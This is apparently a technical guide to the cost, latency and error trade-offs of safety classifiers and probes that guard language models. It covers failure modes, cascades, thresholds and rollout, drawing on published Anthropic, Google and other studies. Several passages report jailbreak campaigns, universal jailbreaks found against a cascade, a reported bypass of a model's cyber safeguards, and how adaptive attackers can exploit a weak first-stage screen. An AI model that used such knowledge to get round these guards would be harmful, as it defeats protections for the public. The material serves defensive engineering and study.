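At the rate that Markov and colleagues found for self-harm, 0.04 per cent, about 4 of those 10,000 requests would be harmful. Failing closed would turn away 9,996 harmless requests to stop these 4, or about 2,500 for each harmful one. This is worthwhile only if answering a harmful request does more damage than refusing 2,500 harmless ones. The damage would have to be even greater if we count the main model's own training to refuse harmful requests, because some of the 4 would get no harmful answer anyway.

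Slow calls cluster when the guard is overloaded, and during an outage every call is late, but the estimate treats slow calls as a random sample of traffic. An hour without the guard would affect about 42,000 requests. Arora's guards took 19 to 39 seconds to load, so even a restart could affect up to about 450 requests. A service that fails open should alert its staff when unchecked requests exceed a set number per minute, and restrict what the main model can do until the guard recovers.

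Before choosing between the two, the operator should reduce the number of late verdicts. In the parallel arrangement, the service doesn't need the verdict until the first token is ready at 600 ms, so a 100 ms timeout gives up half a second that the check could use without delaying the answer. If the check runs first, a 500 ms timeout would delay the slowest answers to about 1.1 seconds, which is usually better than refusing them. After a timeout, the service can use a small encoder classifier, which takes about 10 ms, or send the request to a less capable model. If the original verdict arrives later, the service can still use it to stop the answer midway.

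The right choice for the remaining cases depends on which harm a request involves. The service can't determine this without a verdict, so the operator has to set the rule in advance for each guard, product or tool.

| What the guard protects against | If the verdict is missing | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rude or off-topic answers | Fail open and check the stored conversation later | One bad answer does little damage |
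| Encouragement of self-harm | Fail closed, with a prepared message and a helpline number | A bare error message could hurt someone in a crisis |
| Help with weapons that could kill many people | Fail closed | One miss could outweigh thousands of refusals |
| Payments, deletions and other lasting actions | Fail closed, then retry or ask a person | The service may be unable to undo the action |

OpenAI likewise advises that agents doing cybersecurity work fail closed if the review of a sensitive action times out or is unavailable. One agent can follow different rules for different steps. For instance, it can answer a question about an invoice while the guard is down but refuse to pay the invoice.

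Software may also have a default for what happens when a check crashes instead of returning a verdict. OpenAI's separate Guardrails library has a setting, `raise_guardrail_errors`, that makes the program raise an error when a check fails to run. With any software, the simplest test is to disconnect the guard in a trial system, send a request and see whether the main model answers.

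## Screening cheaply and escalating the doubtful cases

The hosted reasoning guard priced earlier costs $550 a day to check every request and answer in the running example, and takes about 4.8 seconds per verdict. Nearly all of that time and money goes to checking harmless requests. A cascade runs a cheap check on all traffic and passes only the suspicious cases to the expensive one, as OpenAI does with its fast topic classifier and slower reasoning model.

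### The average cost of two stages

Every request pays for the first stage, and only the escalated requests also pay for the second:

average cost = first-stage cost + escalation rate × second-stage cost.

*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a 2025 Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, uses this formula with only the escalation rate of harmless traffic, because harmful requests are too rare to affect the total cost.

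Suppose the first stage is a small encoder classifier that runs on one rented processor, costs $48 a day and escalates 5 per cent of traffic to the reasoning guard. The cascade costs $48 + 0.05 × $550 = $75.50 a day, about a seventh of the $550 it costs to send everything to the reasoning guard. About 95 per cent of requests get a verdict in 10 ms and the rest wait almost 5 seconds, so the long delay appears in the P99 but not in the P90.

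The first stage can flag many harmless requests, because the second stage checks each flagged request before it is refused. If the first stage flags 5 per cent of harmless requests and the second wrongly blocks 1 per cent of those, the cascade blocks 0.05 per cent of harmless requests. That is about 500 a day, compared with nearly 10,000 if 1 per cent of all harmless requests were blocked. The real figure would be higher, because different classifiers often make mistakes on the same requests.

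Misses work the other way. The second stage never sees a harmful request that the first stage passes, so

share caught = share the first stage escalates × share of those the second stage blocks.

If the first stage catches 90 per cent of self-harm prompts and the second catches 95 per cent of those passed to it, the cascade catches 85.5 per cent. Even a perfect second stage could not raise that above 90 per cent, so it makes sense to set the first threshold low. Suppose a lower threshold raises the escalation rate from 5 to 20 per cent and the first stage's catch rate from 90 to 98 per cent. The reasoning guard then checks 32 more of the day's 400 self-harm prompts, for an extra $82.50.

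An operator can estimate what the first stage misses by sending a random sample of passed requests to the second stage. If the first stage catches 90 per cent of self-harm requests, about one passed request in 24,000 would involve self-harm. Checking 250,000 passed requests would cost about $140 and find around ten such cases, but if the second stage wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless requests, it would also raise 2,500 false alarms for people to review.

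### Anthropic's first classifiers

Anthropic has published more about the cost of its checks than most companies have. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which had no cascade. Language models generated training examples from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Anthropic then fine-tuned one classifier on these examples to check requests and another to check answers as they streamed.

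An early prototype refused about 44 per cent of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The improved version used classifiers built from Claude 3.5 Haiku to guard the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical weapons. It was tested automatically on jailbreak attempts, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. The guarded system refused 95 per cent of them, compared with 14 per cent for the main model alone. The classifiers added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model. They also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000.

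The 23.7 per cent is an estimate from list prices. Sharma and colleagues averaged the lengths of 1,000 sampled exchanges, which came to 19,323 input tokens and 607 output tokens, and priced each model's tokens at Anthropic's API rates. Because there were 32 input tokens for every output token, the result depends almost entirely on how much cheaper Haiku's input tokens were than Sonnet's. The running example has four input tokens per output token. If output costs five times as much as input, as it does for Sonnet 5.5, the same classifiers would add about 15 per cent to the cost.

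### From 100 to 27.8

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares that design with three successors. The table sets the overhead of the last-generation system at 100. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

| System | Relative overhead | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack queries | Production traffic refused |
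|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation: separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading the whole exchange | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Production system: probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier judges each answer together with its request, because an answer that looks harmless on its own may be harmful as a reply to a particular question. It more than halved the vulnerability rate, but it cost 50% more than the last generation because it used a larger, Haiku-sized model to read the answers.

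The cascade put a model with about a third of the second stage's cost in front, and escalated about 10 per cent of traffic. If the second stage costs 1 unit per exchange, the average is

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.433 units.

The first stage accounts for 0.333 ÷ 0.433, or 77 per cent, which matches the paper's figure. Splitting the work into two stages therefore gives a 2.3-fold saving over running the second stage on everything. The rest of the fall from 150 to 27.8 came from newer classifiers and more efficient serving.

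Halving the escalation rate to 5 per cent would cut the total cost by only 12 per cent, because every exchange would still go through the first stage. The next large saving had to come from making that stage cheaper.

### Reusing the main model's work

As the main model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe takes these numbers, which the model has to compute anyway, and turns them into a probability of harm:

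*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here *h* is the list of activations for the current token. Training sets the weights *w*, one for each activation, and the constant *b*. The raw score *z* = *w* · *h* + *b* can be any number, and σ maps it to a value between 0 and 1.

A single odd token can get a very high score, so Cunningham, Wei and colleagues train the probe on the average raw score of 16 consecutive tokens. Suppose fifteen tokens score −2 and one scores 8. Alone, the odd token would give a probability of 99.97 per cent. The average is −1.4, which gives 20 per cent. In production the server uses a running average instead:

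new average = α × current score + (1 − α) × previous average,

where α is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The server then has to remember only one number per conversation instead of the last 16 scores.

Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but many harmful exchanges begin harmlessly. The training method therefore gives most weight to the tokens that the probe scores highest. The probe is then hardly penalized for rating the harmless opening of a harmful exchange as harmless, but it is penalized heavily for a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange. Averaging and weighting each reduced the number of successful attacks, and using both worked best.

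The paper estimates the computation needed to read the activations of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, assuming it has 46 layers with 4,096 activations each. Reading all of them would take 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token. A separate guard with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

Anthropic's 2025 study had already compared several ways to reuse the main model's computation, all tested on prompts about biological weapons. One method retrained only the last layer as a classifier.

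| Checker | Cost, as a share of the main model | Separate classifier with similar accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Probe with a running average | 0.1% | Slightly better than one costing 2% |
| Probe after an added question about the prompt | 3% | Slightly better than one costing 2% |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | One costing 25% |

Retraining more layers brought no clear improvement. Both the retrained layer and the running-average probe, when used to screen requests before a full-size classifier, cut the cost more than tenfold without a significant loss of accuracy. The probe does better on a tight budget because it costs less to run. By the cost formula, a cascade that escalates 5 per cent of requests costs 5.1 per cent as much as the full-size classifier if the probe screens them, and 9.25 per cent if the retrained layer does.

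The costs of the probes and the retrained layer are partly illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the architecture of its models confidential. More importantly, the attacks in the test set were aimed at other classifiers. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that a cascade may do worse against people who attack it directly, because they only need to find prompts that the weak first stage classifies as safe with high confidence.

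### The production system

In the system that Anthropic built for production, a probe reads every exchange as the main model writes. When the score passes a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too, and the verdict depends on both:

final score = 0.55 × probe's raw score + 0.45 × classifier's raw score.

Keeping the probe's score helps because the two checkers make different mistakes. On attack data, their scores were less correlated than those of two ordinary classifiers. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar benefit from averaging the two scores in uncertain cases, even when the second model was less accurate than the probe.

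Anthropic ran the system in shadow mode from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. Shadow mode normally means that the checks run on live traffic without affecting users. On traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5 per cent of exchanges and the system flagged 0.05 per cent for refusal. At those rates, the running example would have about 55,000 escalations and 500 refusals a day, so the second stage would clear about 99 per cent of what it reviewed.

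The earlier cascade provides a check on the overhead of 3.5. If 0.433 units correspond to 27.8 on the table's scale, running the second-stage classifier on all traffic would add 64, and 5.5 per cent of that is 3.5. That leaves almost none of the published figure for the probe. But the inputs are approximate. The paper also reports that the newer classifier alone had a third of the exchange classifier's overhead, which would put it at 50 instead of 64.

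Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, gives the overhead as roughly 1 per cent of compute if the system were applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. Anthropic does not show its calculation, but the simplest one is to take 3.5 per cent of the original 23.7 per cent, which gives 0.8 per cent. This assumes that the table's baseline of 100 also added 23.7 per cent to the main model's compute, which is doubtful because the baseline had a smaller answer classifier and guarded a different model. The same check would also add a larger percentage to the compute of a main model smaller than Opus.

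The refusal rates need similar care because two figures are cited for the first generation. The 0.38 per cent figure comes from the 2025 sample of 5,000 conversations, with classifiers for chemical weapons. Anthropic measured the 0.073 per cent figure during the first week on production traffic, using a later implementation of the same design that also covered biological, nuclear and radiological weapons and had new thresholds.

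The 87 per cent drop that Anthropic announced is from a refusal rate of 0.38 per cent to 0.05 per cent. Measured from 0.073 per cent, the drop is 32 per cent. The production system also refused more requests than the two-stage cascade before it. In a service with a million requests a day, it would refuse 500 instead of 360. That increase is small relative to an eightfold saving, but it means the production system was not the best on every measure.

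Part of the increase may come from the probe, which flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. The second stage can overrule the probe, but the probe's score makes up more than half of the final score. A service for chemists or biologists should measure its own refusal rate before relying on the 0.05 per cent figure. Anthropic later had to retrain the biology classifier for Fable 5 to reduce its fallbacks.

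Anthropic invited red-teamers to attack the system for rewards, and they spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability but no universal jailbreak that got all eight questions answered in enough detail. This is encouraging, but the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. At the last-generation system's rate, the same number of attempts would have produced about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and would have produced one or none by chance about one time in nine. Anthropic had also changed some of the questions and rewards between campaigns. Experts working outside the reward programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, with substantial effort.

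### Probes at other laboratories

Google has also put probes into production. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes using them to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The cascade has two thresholds. It passes requests that score below the lower one, blocks those that score above the upper one, and sends only the rest to a language model. This avoids the second call for very low and very high scores, but it can block a harmless request on the probe's score alone, which Anthropic's design never does.

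The cascade had its lowest error when it sent about 8 per cent of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash. It could also beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. These two results presumably come from different settings, because with a nearly free probe, a fiftieth of the cost means escalating only about 2 per cent of requests. The error bars overlap for most settings, so the ranking is uncertain.

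Long prompts were the hardest problem. An ordinary probe trained on short prompts missed 88 per cent of attacks in very long ones, because the harmful part was a tiny fraction of the text. The probe that Kramár and colleagues chose, which scores short stretches of text and keeps the highest score, missed 3 per cent. However, it missed 42 per cent of automatically generated attacks, compared with 21 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

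A newer probe from Reflection AI comes closer to replacing the second stage. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained it on more than a million labelled passages from AI agents' work. It has about 350,000 parameters and carries information forward from earlier tokens, so a score can depend on a much earlier user request.

With thresholds set to flag at most 5 per cent of harmless sessions in a validation set, the probe caught 93.1 per cent of harmful passages, and Kimi K3, a general language model that read the text, caught 72.7 per cent. The comparison gives the probe an advantage because it was trained on labels produced by the same elaborate procedure as the test labels, whereas Kimi K3 had only a prompt and one call per passage.

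Language models did better than the probe where false alarms matter most. On single requests about cybersecurity, the probe caught 78.7 per cent of the harmful ones and flagged 5.7 per cent of the harmless ones. Kimi K3 caught slightly fewer harmful requests, 75.5 per cent, but flagged only 2.9 per cent of the harmless ones. On 3,217 harmless coding sessions, the probe flagged 0.56 per cent and Kimi K3 0.03 per cent. Those rates are very low for a first stage, but a service that refused requests based on the probe alone would still interrupt about one harmless coding session in 180.

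Alfano and colleagues also measured the overhead of serving a probe. Their server held back each token until the probe had scored it. With 64 simultaneous users and the probe on one of the main model's four processors, throughput fell by 4.8 per cent and the median time to first token rose from 288 to 385 ms. The extra 97 ms is about as long as the whole guard call in the running example. Moving the probe to a fifth processor reduced the throughput loss to 0.6 per cent, but required a quarter more hardware. Although a probe's arithmetic takes almost no compute, running it inside a busy server adds overhead that Anthropic's 1 per cent probably leaves out.

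### Cascades without a probe

Probes save money only for the model's developer and for operators who host an open-weight model themselves, because customers of a hosted model normally can't read its activations. Each probe also depends on the model it was trained on, so replacing the main model means training a new probe.

For operators who host their own model, *Undercurrent* (2026) describes software that connects probes to a serving engine. A probe can run as part of generation and stop a request before the next token, or it can run alongside generation. A slow probe running alongside loses data instead of delaying the answer, so it effectively fails open. An operator who wants a probe to block harmful answers therefore needs to run it as part of generation and accept the delay.

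Everyone else can build a cascade from ordinary classifiers, as the delivery company DoorDash did. *SafeChat* (Pereira, 2025) describes how the company screens messages between customers and delivery drivers. The first version had three layers. A free moderation service cleared about 90 per cent of messages, a fast language model examined the rest, and only 0.2 per cent of messages reached a slower, more precise model. After several months, DoorDash used about 10 million data points to train its own small model, which replaced the first two layers.

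According to Pereira, the small model handles 99.8 per cent of messages alone, most of them in under 300 ms, while flagged messages can take up to 3 seconds. Pereira's conference talk *SafeChat*, published in August 2026, reports over 4 million messages a day, with less than 10 per cent reaching the language model. The two percentages are compatible, but at 4 million messages a day they allow for between 8,000 and 400,000 expensive language-model calls. An operator who copies the design should measure the escalation rate before estimating the bill.

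In DoorDash's second stage, a language model scores how threatening, profane or sexual a message is, and the response depends on the severity. DoorDash censors a swear word but delivers the rest of the message. It blocks an insult, and after a threat it also lets the recipient cancel the order at no cost. Incidents involving verbal abuse fell by about half after the launch, but there was no control group, so other changes may have contributed.

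The small model is now in its ninth version. At one point DoorDash had to retrain it because it had been clearing a certain kind of unsafe message as obviously safe. Pereira points out that those messages never reached the language model, so it made no difference whether that model could understand them. DoorDash usually learns of such gaps when a complaint reaches its safety staff, who can then look for the pattern and collect examples for the next round of training.

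## Setting the threshold and changing it safely

Most guards return a score, and the service blocks a request when the score reaches a threshold the operator chose. The operator can change the threshold in seconds without retraining anything, but even a small change can affect thousands of users a day.

### What each step of the threshold costs

Suppose 100 of the million daily requests in the running example are harmful. The table shows invented results for one guard at three thresholds.

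| Threshold | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 70 | 500 | 12% |
| 0.7 | 90 | 4,000 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 95 | 20,000 | 0.5% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 catches 20 more harmful requests and blocks 3,500 more harmless ones, or 175 for each extra catch. Lowering it further to 0.5 blocks 3,200 harmless requests for each extra catch. This ratio rises because the guard catches the obvious cases first, and the remaining harmful requests look much like ordinary ones.

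In the middle row, the guard catches 90 per cent of harmful requests and wrongly blocks only 0.4 per cent of harmless ones, yet about 98 of every 100 blocks are mistakes. If *p* is the share of requests that are harmful, *c* the share of those the guard catches and *f* the false-block rate, then

share of blocks that are correct = *pc* ÷ (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

With *p* = 0.0001, *c* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.004, this gives 90 ÷ 4,090, or 2.2 per cent. On a test set where half the requests are harmful, 99.6 per cent of the same guard's blocks would be correct. A vendor's precision figure, like an F1 score, therefore depends on the share of harmful requests in the test set.

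Catching every harmful request would raise the share of blocks that are correct only from 2.2 to 2.4 per cent. Cutting the false-block rate to 0.05 per cent while still catching 90 harmful requests would raise it to 15 per cent, with about 500 harmless requests blocked a day. No threshold in the table does both, so the operator would need a guard that is better at separating harmful from harmless requests. For half of all blocks to be correct, the false-block rate would have to fall to 0.009 per cent.

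A low share of correct blocks can still be acceptable. Let *M* be the damage done by a miss and *B* the damage done by a false block. Blocking is worthwhile when the probability that a request is harmful exceeds

*B* ÷ (*B* + *M*).

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false block, the service should block anything with more than about a 0.1 per cent chance of being harmful. In the table, that favours a threshold of 0.7, because the next stricter threshold would add 3,200 false blocks for each extra harmful request caught. Sending blocked requests to another capable model lowers *B*, since the user still gets an answer, and so justifies a stricter threshold than refusing outright would.

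### When a score is not a probability

The break-even rule needs a calibrated score, and a guard that is well calibrated on its test set can be far off in production. Suppose developers trained it on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples. A score of 0.9 then means that such a text is nine times as likely to come from the harmful examples as from the harmless ones. To find the odds of harm in live traffic, the operator has to multiply by the odds before the check:

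odds of harm = *s* ÷ (1 − *s*) × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), where *s* is the score.

| Score on balanced data | Probability of harm when 1 request in 10,000 is harmful |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09% |
| 0.99 | 1% |
| 0.999 | 9% |
| 0.9999 | 50% |

This correction assumes that live requests differ from the training examples only in their mix. If users write in a language or style the guard has rarely seen, its scores may be wrong in ways the formula can't correct.

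An operator with labelled production data can instead calibrate the guard's raw score, *z*, by fitting two constants, *a* and *b*, so that σ(*az* + *b*) matches the observed share of harmful requests. Here σ is the function that probes use to turn a score into a probability. If *a* is positive, calibration changes what each score means but keeps the requests in the same order, so it can't reduce misses and false blocks at the same time. It helps with applying the break-even rule, combining two guards' scores or keeping the same policy after replacing a guard.

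An operator can limit false blocks without calibrated scores by scoring a million ordinary requests and setting the threshold at the 500th highest score. At most about 100 of the million are harmful, so at least about 400 of the 500 flagged requests are harmless, and the false-block rate is between about 0.04 and 0.05 per cent. The operator still needs labels to count the harmful requests that the check misses.

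This method needs a finely graded score. The detailed prompt from Kuamr and colleagues asked general models to write a confidence between 0 and 1. Models tend to write a few round numbers, such as 0.9 or 0.95, so thousands of requests can share the same score. The probability of the verdict token usually allows finer adjustment of the threshold, if the provider makes it available.

### Safety against usability in 22 guards

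The same paper measured the trade-off across 22 set-ups: five open-source guards, five commercial services, and four general models with three prompts each. It used ten sets of test prompts, five containing attacks and five testing whether a guard lets legitimate work through. One of the second group, PHTest, consists of harmless prompts that look harmful.

The short prompt listed ten forbidden categories, the detailed one defined them with examples, and the last added a four-step reasoning process. In each table cell, the first number is the share of PHTest prompts blocked and the second is the F1 score on WildJailbreak, an attack set. Kumar and colleagues give only F1 for both sets. Because PHTest's prompts are all harmless, an F1 of *F*, as a fraction, means that the guard allowed *F* ÷ (2 − *F*) of them and blocked the rest.

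| Model | Short prompt | Detailed prompt | Detailed prompt with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.9% / 81.9 | 7.3% / 90.9 | 8.4% / 89.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7.1% / 77.8 | 8.2% / 86.2 | 30.4% / 89.5 |
| Mistral Large | 9.3% / 78.2 | 21.1% / 92.9 | 29.8% / 84.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.5% / 90.6 | 23.5% / 92.7 | 25.0% / 89.5 |

With every model, the detailed prompt improved the score on attacks but also blocked more harmless prompts. GPT-4o's score rose by nine points and its false block rate by 2.4 percentage points, while Mistral Large's score rose by about 15 points and its false block rate by nearly 12 percentage points. Rewriting a guard's prompt can therefore have the same effect as moving its threshold, even when the operator only meant to make the policy clearer.

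Reasoning caused even more harmless prompts to be blocked in all four cases, and on WildJailbreak it helped only Gemini. It helped three of the four models with very long attack prompts, but some reasoning set-ups took more than 8 seconds per request.

The results give less support to the paper's claim that the trade-off is unavoidable. GPT-4o with the detailed prompt blocked a third as many harmless PHTest prompts as Claude with the short prompt, scored slightly higher on WildJailbreak and answered faster, so changing the guard can improve all three measures at once. The models are several generations old, so the table is more useful for showing the pattern than for choosing a model.

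Azure's service shows why an operator should look at more than one error rate. It allowed every PHTest prompt, but its F1 on an attack set called SAGE was 1 out of 100, so it stopped almost none of those attacks. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails had the opposite problem on a public collection of role-play prompts, where its F1 of 11.2 implies that it blocked about 94 per cent. It blocked roughly 10 per cent of Arena, a set of general user questions. The false-block rate depends on the traffic as well as the threshold, so a service for role-play would need different settings from one for general questions.

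The comparison comes from researchers at Enkrypt AI, which sells one of the guards tested. Its guard took about 50 ms and scored 90.4 to 100 on three attack sets that the company's researchers had built. The other sets, where it scored 84.3 and 94.1, deserve more weight.

### Fable 5's safety margin

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with deliberately strict classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. Flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8. The next day, *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026) reported complaints from users. Mike Famulare, who works on disease modelling, said nearly every session on his account switched models on the first turn, including one where he had typed only "hello!". An immunologist reported that the word "cancer" triggered a block.

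The word "hello!" may not have caused the block by itself, because Anthropic's classifiers also check stored memory and other text the model reads. Famulare reported that the session had no repository content, file reads or tool calls, so the cause is unclear. Such complaints can show that a fault exists but not how common it is.

The press reported two very different figures for the size of the problem. The first, from Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), is that under 5 per cent of sessions have at least one fallback, whether the block was right or wrong. The second, about 0.05 per cent of queries, appears in Developments Today's *A powerful model lands with an immediate usability problem*, which attributes it to Anthropic and bases its account on a Fast Company article. The launch announcement doesn't include this second figure.

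Both figures could be true. If each query had an independent 0.05 per cent chance of a fallback, a session of about 100 queries would have a 5 per cent chance of at least one. Coding agents can make that many queries, but most chats don't. Until Anthropic confirms the per-query figure, the session figure is the one to use. Neither figure is a false-block rate. A third figure, 0.03 per cent of traffic, was Anthropic's estimate for a separate safeguard against the development of rival frontier models.

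Anthropic had several reasons for accepting so many false blocks. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon, and a single success could be catastrophic. Legitimate and dangerous work also overlap. Scientists making a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. Sophisticated attackers can present a dangerous task as ordinary research, so a classifier that blocked only obvious cases would not stop them.

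The company therefore launched with almost all biology questions blocked. Refining the classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Anthropic (2026) says in the model's system card that it put robustness and coverage ahead of precision to launch sooner. In terms of the break-even rule, *M* was enormous, and fallback to Opus kept *B* fairly small. The choice was defensible for a few weeks, but the average across all users greatly understates the effect on biologists, who lost the model for nearly all their work.

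Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the same decision for cybersecurity as setting a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the classifier blocks anyway. The margin for Fable 5 was much larger than in any earlier launch. It is meant to catch uncertain cases, but also to ensure that if somebody gets slightly past the classifier, their request is likely to fall within the margin and do little harm.

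The announcement also describes a fix that reduced misses but increased false blocks. On 12 June, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 after learning of a reported way round its cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flags more harmless requests in routine coding and debugging. It does not say how many more. Anthropic says less capable models could produce the same results as Fable 5 had, so the fix probably prevented little additional harm. The main reason for it was to restore access, which returned on 1 July.

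Making a safeguard visible can also widen the margin. According to Developments Today, Anthropic says that people can probe a visible check more easily, so it has to be broader. When the company made its safeguard on frontier model development visible, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

### What the August revision changed

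In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the rules for which biology requests to flag, rather than just raising the threshold, and this cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85 per cent in its tests. The new rules describe harmless uses in detail, and Anthropic asked internal and external experts to comment on them before generating new training data. Questions about lab results, symptoms and school biology now mostly pass, and doctors get more help with clinical work. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a less capable model, which was Opus 5 at the time of the revision.

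If the new classifier lets through only what the new rules allow, at least 85 per cent of the earlier fallbacks were false blocks under those rules. The same reduction would cut the running example's 4,000 false blocks to 600. If the guard still caught 90 harmful requests, 13 per cent of its blocks would then be correct, up from 2.2 per cent. Anthropic's announcement doesn't include a miss rate for either version, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones more accurately and how much came from being more lenient.

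By September 2026, Anthropic listed biology among the categories with its lowest false-positive rates. That doesn't mean most biologists can use the model freely, because a block on a legitimate virologist's request counts as correct if the policy covers dual-use virology. A company can therefore lower its false-positive rate either by improving the classifier or by widening the policy to cover more of the blocked requests. An operator who compares two guards should have people label the same requests under one policy.

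A single threshold for everybody is also wasteful when some users are much less likely to cause harm. For Opus 5 and 5.5, Anthropic considers "trust signals" from each account, and it runs a verification programme for life-science organisations. Suppose verification reduces the share of harmful requests from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million. A score of 0.999 on balanced data would then mean about a 0.1 per cent chance of harm, instead of 9 per cent. Verified users can therefore have a looser threshold than the public, although anyone using a stolen account would benefit from it too.

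### Trying a new version without affecting users

Changing the threshold, policy text, prompt or guard model can shift both error rates, so each change needs a trial. The safest first step is to run the new version in shadow mode, as Anthropic did with its production classifiers, while the old version still decides what users see. Running the hosted reasoning guard priced earlier in shadow mode for a full day would cost about $550.

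People then need to label only the requests on which the versions disagree. Suppose the old guard blocks 4,090 requests a day, the new one blocks 690, and 650 appear in both groups. The new version allows 3,440 requests that the old one blocked, and blocks 40 that the old one allowed. Reviewers can ignore the other 996,520 requests, because both versions make the same decision on them.

A small sample of the newly allowed requests can be misleading. If reviewers read 300 and find nothing harmful, they can be about 95 per cent confident that the true share of harmful requests is below 1 per cent. But 1 per cent of 3,440 is 34 requests, a third of all the harmful requests in the day. Labelling the whole group is better. At a minute per request it takes about 57 hours, which is a modest amount of work for a change that will affect millions of requests.

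Comparing the two versions' disagreements won't find harmful requests that both miss. For these, the operator needs a fixed set of known harmful examples, including every past miss, that developers never use for training. The set has to be fairly large. If a guard catches 90 of 100 examples, its true catch rate could plausibly be from 83 to 94 per cent. If it catches 900 of 1,000, the range narrows to about 88 to 92 per cent.

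The operator should write down the acceptable limits before looking at the results, for example catching at least 90 per cent of the requests that should be blocked, with no more than 600 false blocks a day. Otherwise the operator may be tempted to accept whatever the new version achieves. An operator who chooses the threshold using one set of labelled requests should test it on a separate set, because the best threshold on any sample looks slightly better than it is.

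### Releasing it and going back

A silent trial can't show how people react to a block. They may reword the request, leave, or resend it automatically hundreds of times. So the next step is to let the new version block or allow requests for a small share of users. Assigning whole accounts rather than single requests keeps each conversation under one set of rules.

At 1 per cent of traffic, the new version handles 10,000 requests a day. If it should block 0.4 per cent of harmless requests but blocks 2 per cent, the operator will see about 200 blocks instead of 40 and notice on the first day. If the expected rate is 0.05 per cent, a doubling means 10 blocks instead of 5, which could easily be chance. A guard with few false blocks therefore needs a longer trial or a larger share of traffic, perhaps 10 per cent, before full release.

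Companies may also release a change one platform at a time. Anthropic updated the biology classifier on its own apps and developer platform on 6 August, with Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry to follow. During such a release, the same question can pass on one platform and trigger a fallback on another. Each stored verdict should include the guard's version and threshold, so that staff investigating a complaint can see which rules applied.

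The old version should stay ready until the new one has handled at least one full week of traffic, so that the service can switch back with one setting, without anyone loading a model or editing a prompt by hand. The operator has to restore the model, policy text, prompt template and threshold together, because a threshold of 0.7 may block ten times as many requests on the new guard as on the old one. Keeping the old copy of a small guard running on a rented processor costs about $48 a day.

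An automatic alarm can trigger the switch. At 4,000 blocks a day, a 15-minute window contains about 42 on average, and a jump to 84 is very unlikely to be chance. At 500 a day, each window contains only about 5, so the alarm should use a window of an hour or more. It should track blocks as a share of requests, because the number of blocks rises every evening with traffic.

The alarm also has to cover a sudden fall in blocks, because users won't report one. People complain when a service refuses to discuss cancer, but someone who wanted a harmful answer and got it has no reason to complain. An operator who adjusts the threshold only in response to complaints will gradually make it too lenient. Regularly sending the known harmful examples through the live guard shows whether it still blocks them.

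Rolling back to the old guard is riskier when the new version was released to close a serious gap, because doing so reopens the gap. The service can instead restore the old guard for other topics while developers correct the false blocks. For the affected topic, it can keep the new guard or send requests to a less capable model.

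## Checking every action an agent takes

An agent is a main model that uses tools, for instance to run commands, edit files or send messages, and decides what to do next based on each result. A request such as "find out why the tests fail and fix it" can lead to dozens of tool calls. An input check can't cover these calls, because the request is harmless and the agent has not yet chosen its actions. The guard model has to judge each action before it runs, so its delays and errors add up over the session.

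### One request, a hundred checks

Suppose an agent in the running example takes 100 actions that need a check. It usually needs the result of one action before it can choose the next, so the delays from checking add up.

| Guard | Delay per action | Delay over 100 actions |
|---|---|---|
| One-token verdict | 0.1 s | 10 s |
| Reasoning guard | 4.8 s | 8 minutes |
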